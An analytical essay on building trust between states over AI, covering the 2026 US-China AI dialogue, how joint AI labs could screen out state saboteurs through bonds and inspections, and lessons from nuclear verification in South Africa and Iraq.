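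Before the next round of the dialogue, due in November, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and the consequences for failing to report. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

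It is unclear whether officials also held the planned round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The summit's known results are therefore two general commitments, with no public rules for the incident channel.

### Which states would have refused

For each step, the earlier test is to ask what kind of state would have declined it.

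| Step | State that would have declined |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | One that planned to automate the decision to launch and expected others to find out |
| Agreement to resume talks, May 2026 | One whose leaders saw no use in talking or feared looking weak at home |
| Regular dialogue, September 2026 | One that expected the talks to expose its secrets |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | One that expected to cause serious incidents and thought it would really have to report them |
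| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | One that planned to let AI use force on its own and expected others to find out |

A state that hoped to win a decisive advantage and use it could have accepted all five September measures. It could keep humans in charge of its weapons and still dominate its rivals, and it would want to avoid an accidental war before its AI was ready. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the measures have no means of enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged.

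Suppose that 95% of trustworthy states and 85% of exploitative ones would have taken these steps. Together, the steps would raise the estimated probability that the state is trustworthy from 0.3 to only 0.32. A refusal would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to 0.13, because almost any state had reason to accept.

### Acts that lowered trust

Over the same months, both governments gave each other reasons for suspicion. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials then kept chip export controls out of the New York talks. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit. A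 few days earlier, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

Chip controls protect the United States by slowing a rival's rise, so an American government might well impose them whether it was trustworthy but worried or wanted to secure its own dominance. If 80% of trustworthy states and 95% of exploitative ones would tighten controls in this position, tightening them would lower China's trust from 0.32 to 0.29, slightly below where it stood before the friendly steps.

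Distillation is similarly ambiguous, even if the accusations are correct, because companies in a trustworthy country could do it to save money. It is stronger evidence of their government's aims if officials organised it or protected those responsible.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump opposed global regulation. This difference is weak evidence about either government's aims, because common rules favor a country that is behind in AI over one that leads, whatever their intentions.

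### A basis for costlier steps or cheap talk

Lonergan suggests judging the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. On this view, they can be useful without revealing either side's aims. If a chatbot's error again sends American forces towards a Chinese ship, a working channel could prevent a clash that neither government wants. It could also keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, a mistake that can start a lasting spiral between two trustworthy states.

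Talks can also prepare the way for costlier signals. The 1963 hotline, for example, came before the test ban. Patell and Guest value diplomacy mainly because it gives governments a place to negotiate and monitor stronger commitments. Regular meetings also let each side check whether the other's aims are changing, which a single promise cannot do. China's willingness to keep talking after the distillation accusations is therefore mildly encouraging, although a state biding its time would have kept talking too.

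A sceptic could argue that nothing in the record shows the two states moving towards costlier commitments. Two years after the statement on nuclear weapons, the leaders made a broader statement of the same kind, again without verification. The talks do not cover access to chips, the issue that matters most to the balance of AI power. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

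The steps so far are close to cheap talk as evidence of good faith. They are more useful as protection against accidents, provided that the two governments make the channel work. Whether they lead to further progress will depend on the rules the governments write for the channel. A duty to report serious incidents promptly, even those the other side could not have detected, would be most burdensome for a government with a dangerous secret programme. If 60% of trustworthy states and 20% of exploitative ones would volunteer such a report, a single report would raise trust from 0.3 to 0.56, above the threshold of 1/2.

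An exploitative state might still report a few embarrassing failures and conceal the breakthrough that could make it dominant. The two governments could therefore extend the duty to report to cover large advances in capability, before the developer uses the system. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could provide a common measure of which advances count. A state that hoped to surprise its rivals would have strong reason to refuse this duty, since reporting would warn them while they could still respond. But an honest state would also hesitate, because the same warning could help a hostile rival catch up or decide when to attack.

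## What a saboteur in a joint AI lab would refuse to do

The members of a joint AI lab would build one model together, whereas governments that only use incident channels and summits each build their own. Each member would therefore have to judge whether a partner was a saboteur, a member that covertly works to damage the shared model or bend it to its own advantage. A saboteur would try to look generous, so its partners need to know which generous acts would spoil its plans. Those acts depend on what the saboteur wants.

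### Plans for joint labs

In May 2022, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute with a laboratory at an established university (Stanford HAI 2022). Later proposals, such as one for a merged American-Chinese lab, are for labs that would train some of the world's most capable models.

One such lab is now planned. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have pledged €800 million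 over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The seven governments are close allies and have less reason to suspect one another than the United States and China would.

Nobody has yet observed how honest members and saboteurs behave in a joint AI lab, so the case for any particular signal rests on theory about what each kind of member would gain or lose by giving it.

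### What a saboteur might want

One kind of saboteur, the wrecker, is a state that wants the joint project to fail or fall behind while its own national programme advances. Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint lab would end the AI race only while it remained the best in the world, since each member could then be sure that nobody had anything better. A wrecker would keep its partners busy with a second-rate model while it built a better one at home.

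Few states could gain much by sabotaging a joint AI lab. Popa-Fabre and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They doubt that any mid-sized economy could sustain a leading programme alone. If one of these countries wrecked a joint project, it would probably end up depending on American or Chinese models. Sabotage is therefore a greater worry in an American-Chinese lab than in a European one.

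Another kind of saboteur, a hijacker, is a state that wants the joint model to work very well but secretly favour that state. According to Popa-Fabre and colleagues, a state could copy the data of countries that depend on its AI, cut off or degrade their service, withhold the best capabilities and build its own values into the model. A hijacker would gain some of these powers over partners who thought they owned the model jointly. It needs no national programme of its own and wants the lab to succeed, so it may be the most helpful member until the model is in use.

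In the third case, an honest member government unknowingly employs a saboteur, who may work for a foreign intelligence service or a competing company, or act from private conviction. Because the government does not know about the insider, nothing it does voluntarily can reveal whether it has one. Some measures can still limit the damage.

### Money, computing power and everyday use

Paying more than one's share is one of the weakest ways to show commitment, though it is the most obvious. Suppose membership is worth 10 to an honest member and 25 to a saboteur, because the saboteur hopes to gain an advantage over all its partners. Any fee high enough to deter the saboteur would also drive out the honest member, as with the sunk costs in the previous section.

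Contributing AI chips is better evidence than contributing money that a state is not a wrecker, because a wrecker needs its chips at home. Popa-Fabre and colleagues projected in 2025 that the cost of a leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion that year to $6.6 billion in 2028. A state that commits most of its chips to the joint lab has little left for a rival project on that scale, but its partners can verify this only if they know how many chips it owns. A hijacker would gladly contribute chips, since they would improve a model it expected to control.

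A government can also try to reassure its partner by running its own ministries on the joint model. A wrecker that had degraded the model would prefer to avoid this, because its own ministries would suffer. A hijacker would have no such reason to avoid it, since the model is loyal to it. An honest government would also adopt a model that a disloyal insider had secretly sabotaged, so its adoption shows only that it knows of no fault.

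Suppose the partners see a 70% chance that a member is honest, a 15% chance that it is a wrecker and a 15% chance that it is a hijacker. Suppose also that 80% of honest governments and 80% of hijackers would run their ministries on the model, but only 10% of wreckers. If the member does so, Bayes' rule gives these new probabilities:

| Kind of member | Before | After it adopts the model |
|---|---|---|
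| Honest | 70% | 81% |
| Wrecker | 15% | 2% |
| Hijacker | 15% | 17% |

After adoption, trust in the member rises, and so does the chance that it is a hijacker. Partners who took adoption as general proof of good faith would be less alert to that remaining danger.

Adopting the model is weaker evidence against sabotage if each member uses a different version, as in Goldstein and Salib's plan, because a government that used only its own version would not suffer from faults confined to its partner's. The model must also be used for important work. A wrecker could tolerate a poor model in an office that answers routine letters, but probably not in its finance ministry. An honest government might also hesitate to use it there, for fear that a partner was a hijacker, so refusal is only weak evidence of sabotage.

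### Closing or opening a national programme

A wrecker gains from the joint lab's failure only if it has a better alternative at home, so closing its national programme would reduce its payoff from 25 to about zero. An honest member that closed its programme would lose its fallback in case the partnership collapsed. If that fallback is worth 3, membership is still worth 7 to it after the closure. A hijacker that gave up the same fallback would still have 22. A real closure therefore deters a wrecker but does little to deter a hijacker. It also leaves an honest government more dependent on the joint model and more exposed to anything a disloyal insider does to that model.

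Forethought would require members to ban all training of frontier models outside the project, and the partners would have to confirm that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking AI chips is more promising than looking for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and many smaller sites can increasingly share one training run. Inspectors could begin by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. A state that had already hidden a stock of chips could still appear to have closed its own programme.

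A member could instead keep its national programme and let its partners test its best models and see what it plans to train. This suits Goldstein and Salib's purpose well, because the partners would learn whether anyone had overtaken the joint lab. An honest member would also keep its fallback. But private companies own many of the leading models and would object to showing them to foreign competitors. Opening the national programme would also not expose a hijacker's plan, which lies inside the joint lab.

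### Letting partners choose and inspect

Hijackers are more likely to refuse measures that take away control of their contributions. For example, each member could offer more staff than the lab needs and let its partners choose among them. If a state offered 100 researchers and its partners picked 40 without knowing which ones it favoured, a plot that depended on three particular people would have about a 6% chance of getting all three into the lab. A wrecker would have another reason to object, because its partners would pick its best researchers, whom it needs at home.

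The same rule gives some protection against an insider, even if his government doesn't know about him. A lone insider among the 100 would have a 40% chance of being picked, whereas he would almost certainly be picked if his government relied on him and put his name forward.

Partners could choose data in the same way. Popa-Fabre and colleagues propose a partnership that would pool specialised data and the work of experts who label it. Outsiders find such material hard to judge, so a member could show good faith by offering a large archive and letting others decide which parts to use. A saboteur could not count on any given part being used.

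Letting partners choose among a member's candidates can harm honest members too. Partners might pick people they hope to recruit later, or might themselves be saboteurs who prefer weak candidates. Drawing lots among candidates whom everyone accepts as qualified would prevent much of this, though the lab would lose some freedom to build the best team.

Finally, a member can open its contributions to inspection by the partners that trust it least. Agreeing to this is risky for either kind of saboteur. An honest government that worries about insiders has reason to welcome inspectors, who may find what its own security service missed. Inspection also exposes secrets, which matters more in some lab designs than in others. Goldstein and Salib want the lab to spread ideas between its American and Chinese staff, among other purposes, so the members of their lab would have less to hide from each other.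 Forethought wants very strong information security, mainly against theft by outsiders, and every additional inspector makes that harder to achieve.

| Signal | Would a wrecker refuse? | Would a hijacker refuse? | Does it help against a disloyal insider? | Main cost to an honest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying more money | No, unless the sum exceeds its hoped-for gain | No, for the same reason | No | The money |
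| Contributing more chips | Often, if chips are scarce and partners know its total | No | No | Other uses of the chips |
| Opening its contributions to inspection | Yes, if inspectors have a fair chance of finding sabotage | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Exposed secrets and false accusations |
| Letting partners choose staff and data | Often | Often | Partly | Less control, and partners may poach staff |
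| Using the joint model in its ministries | Usually, if the use is important | No | No | Harm if a partner has tampered |
| Closing its national programme | Yes, if partners can confirm the closure | No | No, and it raises the damage an insider can do | Loss of a fallback |
| Opening its national programme | Yes, if it cannot hide a better one | No | No | Exposed commercial secrets |
| Posting a forfeitable bond | Yes, if detection is good enough | Yes, on the same condition | Only by giving the government a reason to vet its staff | Possible loss of the bond through error or an insider's acts |

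Members learn most by combining signals that deter different saboteurs. In the ministries example, a member that had adopted the joint model had an 81% chance of being honest, a 2% chance of being a wrecker and a 17% chance of being a hijacker. Suppose the member then lets its partners choose its staff, as 70% of honest members, 30% of wreckers and 20% of hijackers would. The chance that it is honest rises to 93%, and the chance that it is a hijacker falls to 6%. Running another ministry on the joint model would have added very little evidence, because any hijacker that had adopted it once would do so again.

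### How large a bond must be

A bond is money that a member deposits and loses if inspectors find that the member has committed sabotage. It is a reducible cost, since a member that behaves well gets the money back, and it could deter both kinds of saboteur. But inspectors make mistakes, so an honest member might also lose its bond.

Let B be the value of membership to an honest member and f the probability that inspectors wrongly find it guilty. Let G be the value of membership to a saboteur and q the probability that inspectors catch it. If the bond is X, an honest member expects to lose fX and joins as long as fX is no more than B. A saboteur expects to lose qX and stays away once qX is at least G. A bond that separates them must therefore satisfy

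G/q ≤ X ≤ B/f.

There is a range of such bonds only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which means that

q/f > G/B.

The left side is how many times more likely inspectors are to condemn a guilty member than an innocent one. The right side is how many times more a saboteur values membership than an innocent member does. With B = 10, G = 25 and f = 2%, the possibilities are as follows.

| Chance of catching a saboteur (q) | Smallest bond that deters a saboteur | Largest bond an honest member will post | Does any bond work? |
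|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83 | 500 | Yes |
| 10% | 250 | 500 | Yes |
| 5% | 500 | 500 | Only at the exact limit |
| 3% | 833 | 500 | No |

The bond works even if inspectors miss 70% of saboteurs, because the large loss makes up for the small chance of detection. But inspectors must rarely accuse innocent members. If q stays at 30% but f rises to 10%, an honest member will post no more than 100, so the bond has to be between 83 and 100. When f exceeds 12%, any bond large enough to deter a saboteur also deters honest members.

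Under the formula, a member found guilty keeps the benefits of membership. If guilt also meant expulsion and the loss of everything the member had hoped to gain, bonds from about 58 to 490 would work when q is 30% and f is 2%. The upper limit would fall much further if the deposit earned nothing while it was tied up. If this cost every member 4% of the deposit's value, then even without expulsion an honest member would post at most 167, though a bond of 74 would be enough to deter a saboteur.

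### Where a bond would fail

If membership were worth $10 billion to an honest state, the smallest effective bond at a 30% detection rate would be about $83 billion. That is about four times the $20.6 billion that Popa-Fabre and colleagues projected for the leading computing cluster of 2028. If no government would deposit more than $50 billion, inspectors would have to catch at least half of all saboteurs. A lab could lower the required bond by reducing what a saboteur can gain, for example by delaying military use of the model until every member has tested it.

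No bond can screen out a saboteur whose prize is great enough. Even if inspectors caught every saboteur, a false-finding rate of 2% would limit the ratio q/f to 50. A saboteur that valued its plan at more than 500, fifty times what an honest member gains, would therefore accept any bond that an honest member would. A state that expected the model to give it lasting dominance might well value its plan that highly. It might also expect to take the deposit back by force, as with an escrow between rival states.

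Disloyal insiders make a bond riskier for honest governments, because inspectors who find real sabotage may be unable to tell who ordered it. Suppose an honest government sees a 10% chance that it has such an insider, whose sabotage inspectors would detect and blame on the government 30% of the time. Its total chance of losing the bond is then

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048,

and the most it will post falls from 500 to 208. If it puts the chance of an insider at 30%, it will post only 96, and at 40% only 76, which is too little to deter a saboteur. The bond does give the government a strong reason to vet its people. It would work better still if a government that found and reported its own insider could keep most of its deposit.

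Partners should not keep the money that a condemned member forfeits, because each would then gain from a guilty verdict, and f would rise. A neutral holder could spend it on something that benefits none of the accusers.

### How well inspectors can detect tampering

The value of a bond depends on q and f, and nobody has measured either for a joint AI lab. Research on international verification gives a rough idea of what inspectors could do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. Inspectors have to check the known models and rule out hidden ones. Checking a joint lab's model includes confirming that it came from the data, code and computing its makers declared, and would help against both kinds of saboteur. Ruling out hidden projects would help against a wrecker.

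Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could start soonest, while states could probably get round the technical measures until researchers made substantial progress. Similarly, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) lists cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules among the mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governance.

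Even a reliable record of how a model was made would not prove the model was sound, so inspectors would also have to test it. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluating models too immature to verify many important properties. They are more hopeful about access, since physical inspection can often replace technical tools that are not ready. A joint lab has an advantage in access over two separate national programmes because its members already share buildings, staff and records.

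Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a plot that involves many people. If each participant had an independent 3% chance of reporting it, a government plot with ten participants would be exposed about 26% of the time, well above the 5% needed in the bond example. An insider acting alone has no accomplices who could report him. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. False reports would also raise f, so investigators would have to check an accusation before anyone lost a bond.

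*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a dissent channel for technical staff, with a surrogate to speak for those who want to stay anonymous. The proposal is for a project run by the US government alone. In a joint lab, the channel would have to lead to someone outside the employee's own government, since that government might be the saboteur.

### Agreeing to an inspection and passing one

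Passing an imperfect inspection is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose trust in a member is 0.9, inspectors catch 30% of saboteurs and they wrongly condemn 2% of honest members. A clean result raises trust only to

(0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.93,

because most saboteurs would have passed too. A finding of guilt lowers it to 0.38.

The member's willingness to stake a bond on the same inspection can reveal much more. With a bond of 200, an honest member expects to lose 4 and keep a net gain of 6. A saboteur expects to lose 60, more than twice what it hopes to gain. If the partners have estimated these values correctly, only an honest member will post the bond, because the inspection makes a false promise too expensive for a saboteur. The partners can therefore trust a member that posts it before the inspectors start.

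The partners may be wrong about how much a saboteur values its plan. A saboteur that valued it at 100 instead of 25 would still post a bond of 200, since its expected loss would be only 60. A bond of 400 would deter it, but would cost an honest member 8 of the 10 it gains from membership. The members therefore have to choose between deterring more ambitious saboteurs and keeping honest partners that are only moderately keen to join.

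Refusing an inspection is also evidence of sabotage. Baker and colleagues note that others could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. How far trust should fall depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose the others initially put the probability that a state is honest at 0.9. If 60% of saboteurs but only 5% of honest states would refuse, a refusal lowers that probability to 0.43. If 40% of honest states would also refuse, because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, it falls only to 0.86. An inspection that protects secrets therefore makes refusal stronger evidence of sabotage and removes a saboteur's best excuse.

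Rivals have designed such inspections together before. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Both sides could see what the instruments recorded before relying on them to enforce a treaty. Members of a joint AI lab could similarly test inspection methods on a model of little value. Their conduct in the trial would also be mild evidence of their intent, since a saboteur would have reason to argue for weaker methods. An honest member with valuable secrets might do the same, so its partners would have to ask whether it had proposed an equally effective but less intrusive method.

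### The price of admission

Conditions for joining can separate honest applicants from saboteurs before the lab starts work. Kydd analysed a similar problem in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, a 2001 article about NATO's expansion into central and eastern Europe after the Cold War. Existing members wanted partners that would cooperate with one another and with the alliance, but every applicant had reason to say it would. NATO therefore expected applicants to put their armed forces under democratic civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours over borders and minorities.

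In Kydd's account, a state that intended to live peacefully with its neighbours gave up little by meeting these conditions for joining NATO, but a state that wanted NATO's protection while it pursued an old quarrel would have had to give up the quarrel. In 1996, for example, Hungary and Romania, which both wanted to join, signed a treaty that confirmed their border and promised protection for minorities. The conditions have to be demanding enough to put off states that do not mean to cooperate, but easy enough for the others to accept.

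An entry fee would not keep a saboteur out of a joint AI lab, because the saboteur is willing to pay more than an honest member. A bond can, because inspection makes a saboteur more likely to forfeit it. A bond of 200 costs an honest member 4 on average and a saboteur 60. Closing a national programme is also a greater sacrifice for a saboteur than for an honest member, but only if the saboteur wants to wreck the lab.

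NATO's treaty contains no procedure for expelling a member, so a government that met the conditions to join could later neglect them. A lab could avoid this weakness by holding each bond until well after the finished model was in use and repeating its inspections whenever a member's government changed.

Kydd also discusses how enlargement could build trust among NATO's members while lowering Russia's trust in all of them, since Russia could not be sure that the larger alliance was only for defence. A joint AI lab could alarm China, or the United States, in the same way, even if it screened its members very well. Forethought tries to reduce this alarm by offering countries that agree not to train frontier models a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose AI-related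 trade with the project. The agreement not to train frontier models is another condition of admission, but it would screen poorly for hostility, because a peaceful government might refuse if it feared depending on a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

### Trust among several members

High trust between each pair of members may not be enough for a large lab. If each of five members is honest with probability 0.9, and their aims are independent, the probability that all five are honest is

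0.9⁵ = 0.59.

With the same level of trust in each member, the chance of having no saboteur would be 48% for the seven countries of EFAI and 39% for the nine founders in Forethought's plan. A five-member lab that wanted to be 90% sure of having no saboteur would need to be about 98% sure of each member.

The effect on cooperation is just as large. Suppose that a single saboteur can spoil the model for everyone and that a trustworthy member needs a probability of at least 1/2 that all its partners are honest. It then needs trust of at least 0.5 in a single partner, 0.84 in each of four partners, or 0.92 in each of eight. Governments that would work together in pairs might therefore be right to refuse a larger project.

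These figures would be too pessimistic if the members' honesty were linked, as it might be among close allies with similar governments and a long record of cooperation. The chance that all five were honest would then be higher than 0.59. But if one member were a saboteur, the others would be more likely to be saboteurs too.

The number of members matters less if no member can do serious harm alone. Suppose every change to the model needs approval from reviewers in a second country, so that sabotage succeeds only if two members conspire. If each of five members has a 0.9 chance of being honest, the chance of having at most one saboteur is 0.92. Forethought's plan applies the same principle to theft by splitting the model weights so that six of the nine founders are needed to unlock them. At the same level of trust, the chance of six or more saboteurs is below one in 10,000 if the founders'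 aims are independent. Splitting the weights would not stop a member from tampering with its own contribution before training, so the lab would also need reviewers from a second country.

A larger membership also means more mistaken accusations. If inspectors wrongly condemn 2% of honest members, the chance that they will condemn at least one is about 10% in a lab with five members, all honest, and 17% in a lab with nine. The members should agree before the first inspection on how an accused government can clear its name, because afterwards each will know whether a lenient rule would help a friend or a rival.

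## How an innocent member can answer suspicion after an unexplained fault

Bonds and inspections can make the members of a joint AI lab fairly confident in one another when training starts, but a model can then fail in a way nobody can explain. Suppose it performs badly in one partner's language, and engineers trace the problem to data from another member, A. A has done nothing wrong, but its partners can't be sure of that.

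### How much a fault should raise suspicion

Suppose the partners put the chance that A is a saboteur at 5%. Suppose also that a fault like this appears in 20% of honest training runs and 60% of sabotaged ones. After the fault, Bayes' rule puts that chance at

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.22 = 0.14.

Suspicion has almost tripled, but an innocent cause is still about six times as likely as sabotage. Trust in A has fallen from 0.95 to 0.86, which is still well above the threshold of 1/2.

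A second, independent fault would lower trust to 0.68 and a third to 0.41. The project could fail sooner if the partners began to hedge. After two faults they might withdraw some staff, and A might respond by holding back data. With the percentages from the earlier hedging example, A's response would lower trust to 0.51, and a second such response would lower it to 0.35, which is below the threshold even though nobody cheated.

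If one undiscovered bug causes all the faults, repeated faults add no evidence, and trust in A would stay at 86%. With these figures, a run without the fault is twice as likely if A is honest, so two such runs after the first fault would cut suspicion from 14% to about 4%.

The estimate that 20% of honest runs have the fault matters most, and it may be too low. Developers do not fully understand how a model's performance depends on the computing power used to train it, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise them. If half of all honest runs had the fault, one occurrence would raise suspicion only from 5% to 6%. A's easiest reply is therefore to show how often the same fault has appeared in models it had no reason to spoil, such as its own national ones.

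### When silence looks guilty

A could also open its training records. If doing so were almost no burden and would clear an honest member, every honest member would do it, and partners could treat a refusal as an admission of guilt.

Economists call this argument unravelling, and it also works when members have different amounts to hide. Suppose partners give a member's records 3 points if they are spotless, 2 if they show minor carelessness, 1 for serious negligence and 0 for sabotage, and think each equally likely. They give a silent member the average, 1.5, so members with 3 or 2 points gain by opening their records. The average for those still silent is then 0.5, so the negligent member gains by opening its records too. Only the saboteur stays silent, so partners can identify it by its silence.

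Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, apply similar reasoning to weapons. A state can let its rival inspect it to show that it is not secretly arming. In their model, if inspectors learn nothing else of military value, the two sides can always agree to limit arms, however tempting cheating is. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to be close enough to satisfy the rival, but not so close that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

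Innocent members of a joint AI lab may also refuse access to their records to protect their secrets. If saboteurs always refuse and 5% of innocent members do too, a refusal after the first fault lowers trust in A from 0.86 to 0.24. If 20% of innocent members refuse, trust falls only to 0.56, and the partners keep cooperating. Innocent members with less valuable secrets then have no need to open their records either, and once they also refuse, a refusal is no longer evidence of guilt.

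After one fault, the argument fails in this way once about 16% of innocent members have secrets they will not reveal, and after two faults, once 47% do. After three, trust is below the threshold even if every innocent member would refuse, so A has to offer some other evidence. Secrecy is therefore a much better excuse after one fault than after several.

### Partial access and trusted examiners

Member A can protect its secrets by opening only the records that bear on the fault, or by letting an examiner see everything and report only whether there was tampering. Refusing both would again be strong evidence of guilt.

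Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes a programme from 1996 to 2002 involving Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It tested "information barriers", which let a machine make a judgement without showing inspectors classified details. The remaining leaks of classified information might have been acceptable between two states that already had the bomb, but not with inspectors from up to 180 countries. The programme ended without anyone putting the system into use.

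A human examiner can be easier to arrange. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it turned out to have bomb drawings from Pakistan. The IAEA had a French and an American weapons engineer examine them. Both engineers' countries already had nuclear weapons, so the drawings were of little use to them. A joint AI lab could likewise look for an examiner who already has methods comparable to A's or has no use for them. The partners would also have to trust the examiner, and they might not if A alone had made the choice.

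### South Africa opens its records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh. In February 1990 its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered them destroyed. In July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that October it declared its highly enriched uranium, the material used in the bombs, to the IAEA. It did not mention the bombs, and the treaty did not require it to.

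In September 1992 the inspectors reported that the amount of uranium-235 that had entered two enrichment plants did not appear to match the amount that had come out. The difference might have been due to a measurement error or a hidden stock.

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs and offered the IAEA full access. Stumpf (1995), who had chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, describes the invitation as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". Inspectors agreed not to investigate the military systems that might have carried the bombs, or the foreign suppliers, who could have faced prosecution over the findings. Kelley, who examined the weapons programme for the IAEA, reports that the inspectors were able to resolve the case despite both limits.

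The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the inspectors' review of many thousands of operating records from the pilot plant that had made the bomb material, covering shutdowns and unusual chemical losses. They concluded that the uranium balance was consistent after all, and that the declared amount of bomb material matched what the plant could have made. A government with a hidden bomb would have had good reason to withhold these records, because the missing uranium might have shown up as a gap.

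Some things remained unproven. Officials had finished destroying the weapons programme's documents the day before de Klerk's speech, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices. The inspectors could report only that they had found no sign of surviving weapons parts. According to South African History Online, the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all seven devices. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency did not judge all of the country's nuclear material to be in peaceful use until its 2010 statement.

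### Iraq destroys its proof

By 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it failed to convince the United States of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council had made the lifting of sanctions depend on Iraq's disarmament. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that uses recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, describes how Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons that year, along with records that could have proved it had done so. The leadership hoped that inspectors would find nothing and soon leave. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, told the official preparing the nuclear declaration to include only activities that were already known.

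The inspectors had much greater powers than in South Africa, and in September 1991 they seized reports describing the bomb programme. Each discovery like this showed that Iraq's previous account had been false. In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over boxes of hidden documents that it had moved to his chicken farm. A later CIA review judged this a genuine attempt to come clean. But the documents revealed work that the UN had not suspected, which at the time made Iraq look like an even more skilful deceiver.

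*Sanctions with Inspectors* attributes Iraq's evasions mainly to fear that every admission would bring more punishment. American officials gave Saddam reason to doubt that honesty would help. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed, and in 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official US policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the same problem, in which new revelations made sanctions relief unlikely but continued denial also prevented it.

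Iraq also had other secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam. This fear was reasonable, since almost all the American nuclear inspectors came from US intelligence units, according to Kelley. Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, but *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence for it.

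Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in late 2002. This time Iraq cooperated extensively, and according to Kelley the inspectors thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear programme. The invasion still went ahead in March 2003. US intelligence agencies had mostly presumed that a programme existed, and because Iraq had hidden one before, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

Even complete proof of disarmament might not have prevented the Iraq War if the Bush administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes this account of its motives as one of two schools among scholars. The other holds that the administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links with terrorists, and Debs and Monteiro take that view in *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*.

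### What separated the two cases

South Africa and Iraq differed in more than their openness. South Africa had broken no nuclear agreement, and the threats to its security had eased. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and violated its agreement with the IAEA. It was innocent of having stockpiles, but the postwar investigation that Coe and Vaynman cite found that it planned to restart its weapons programmes after sanctions ended.

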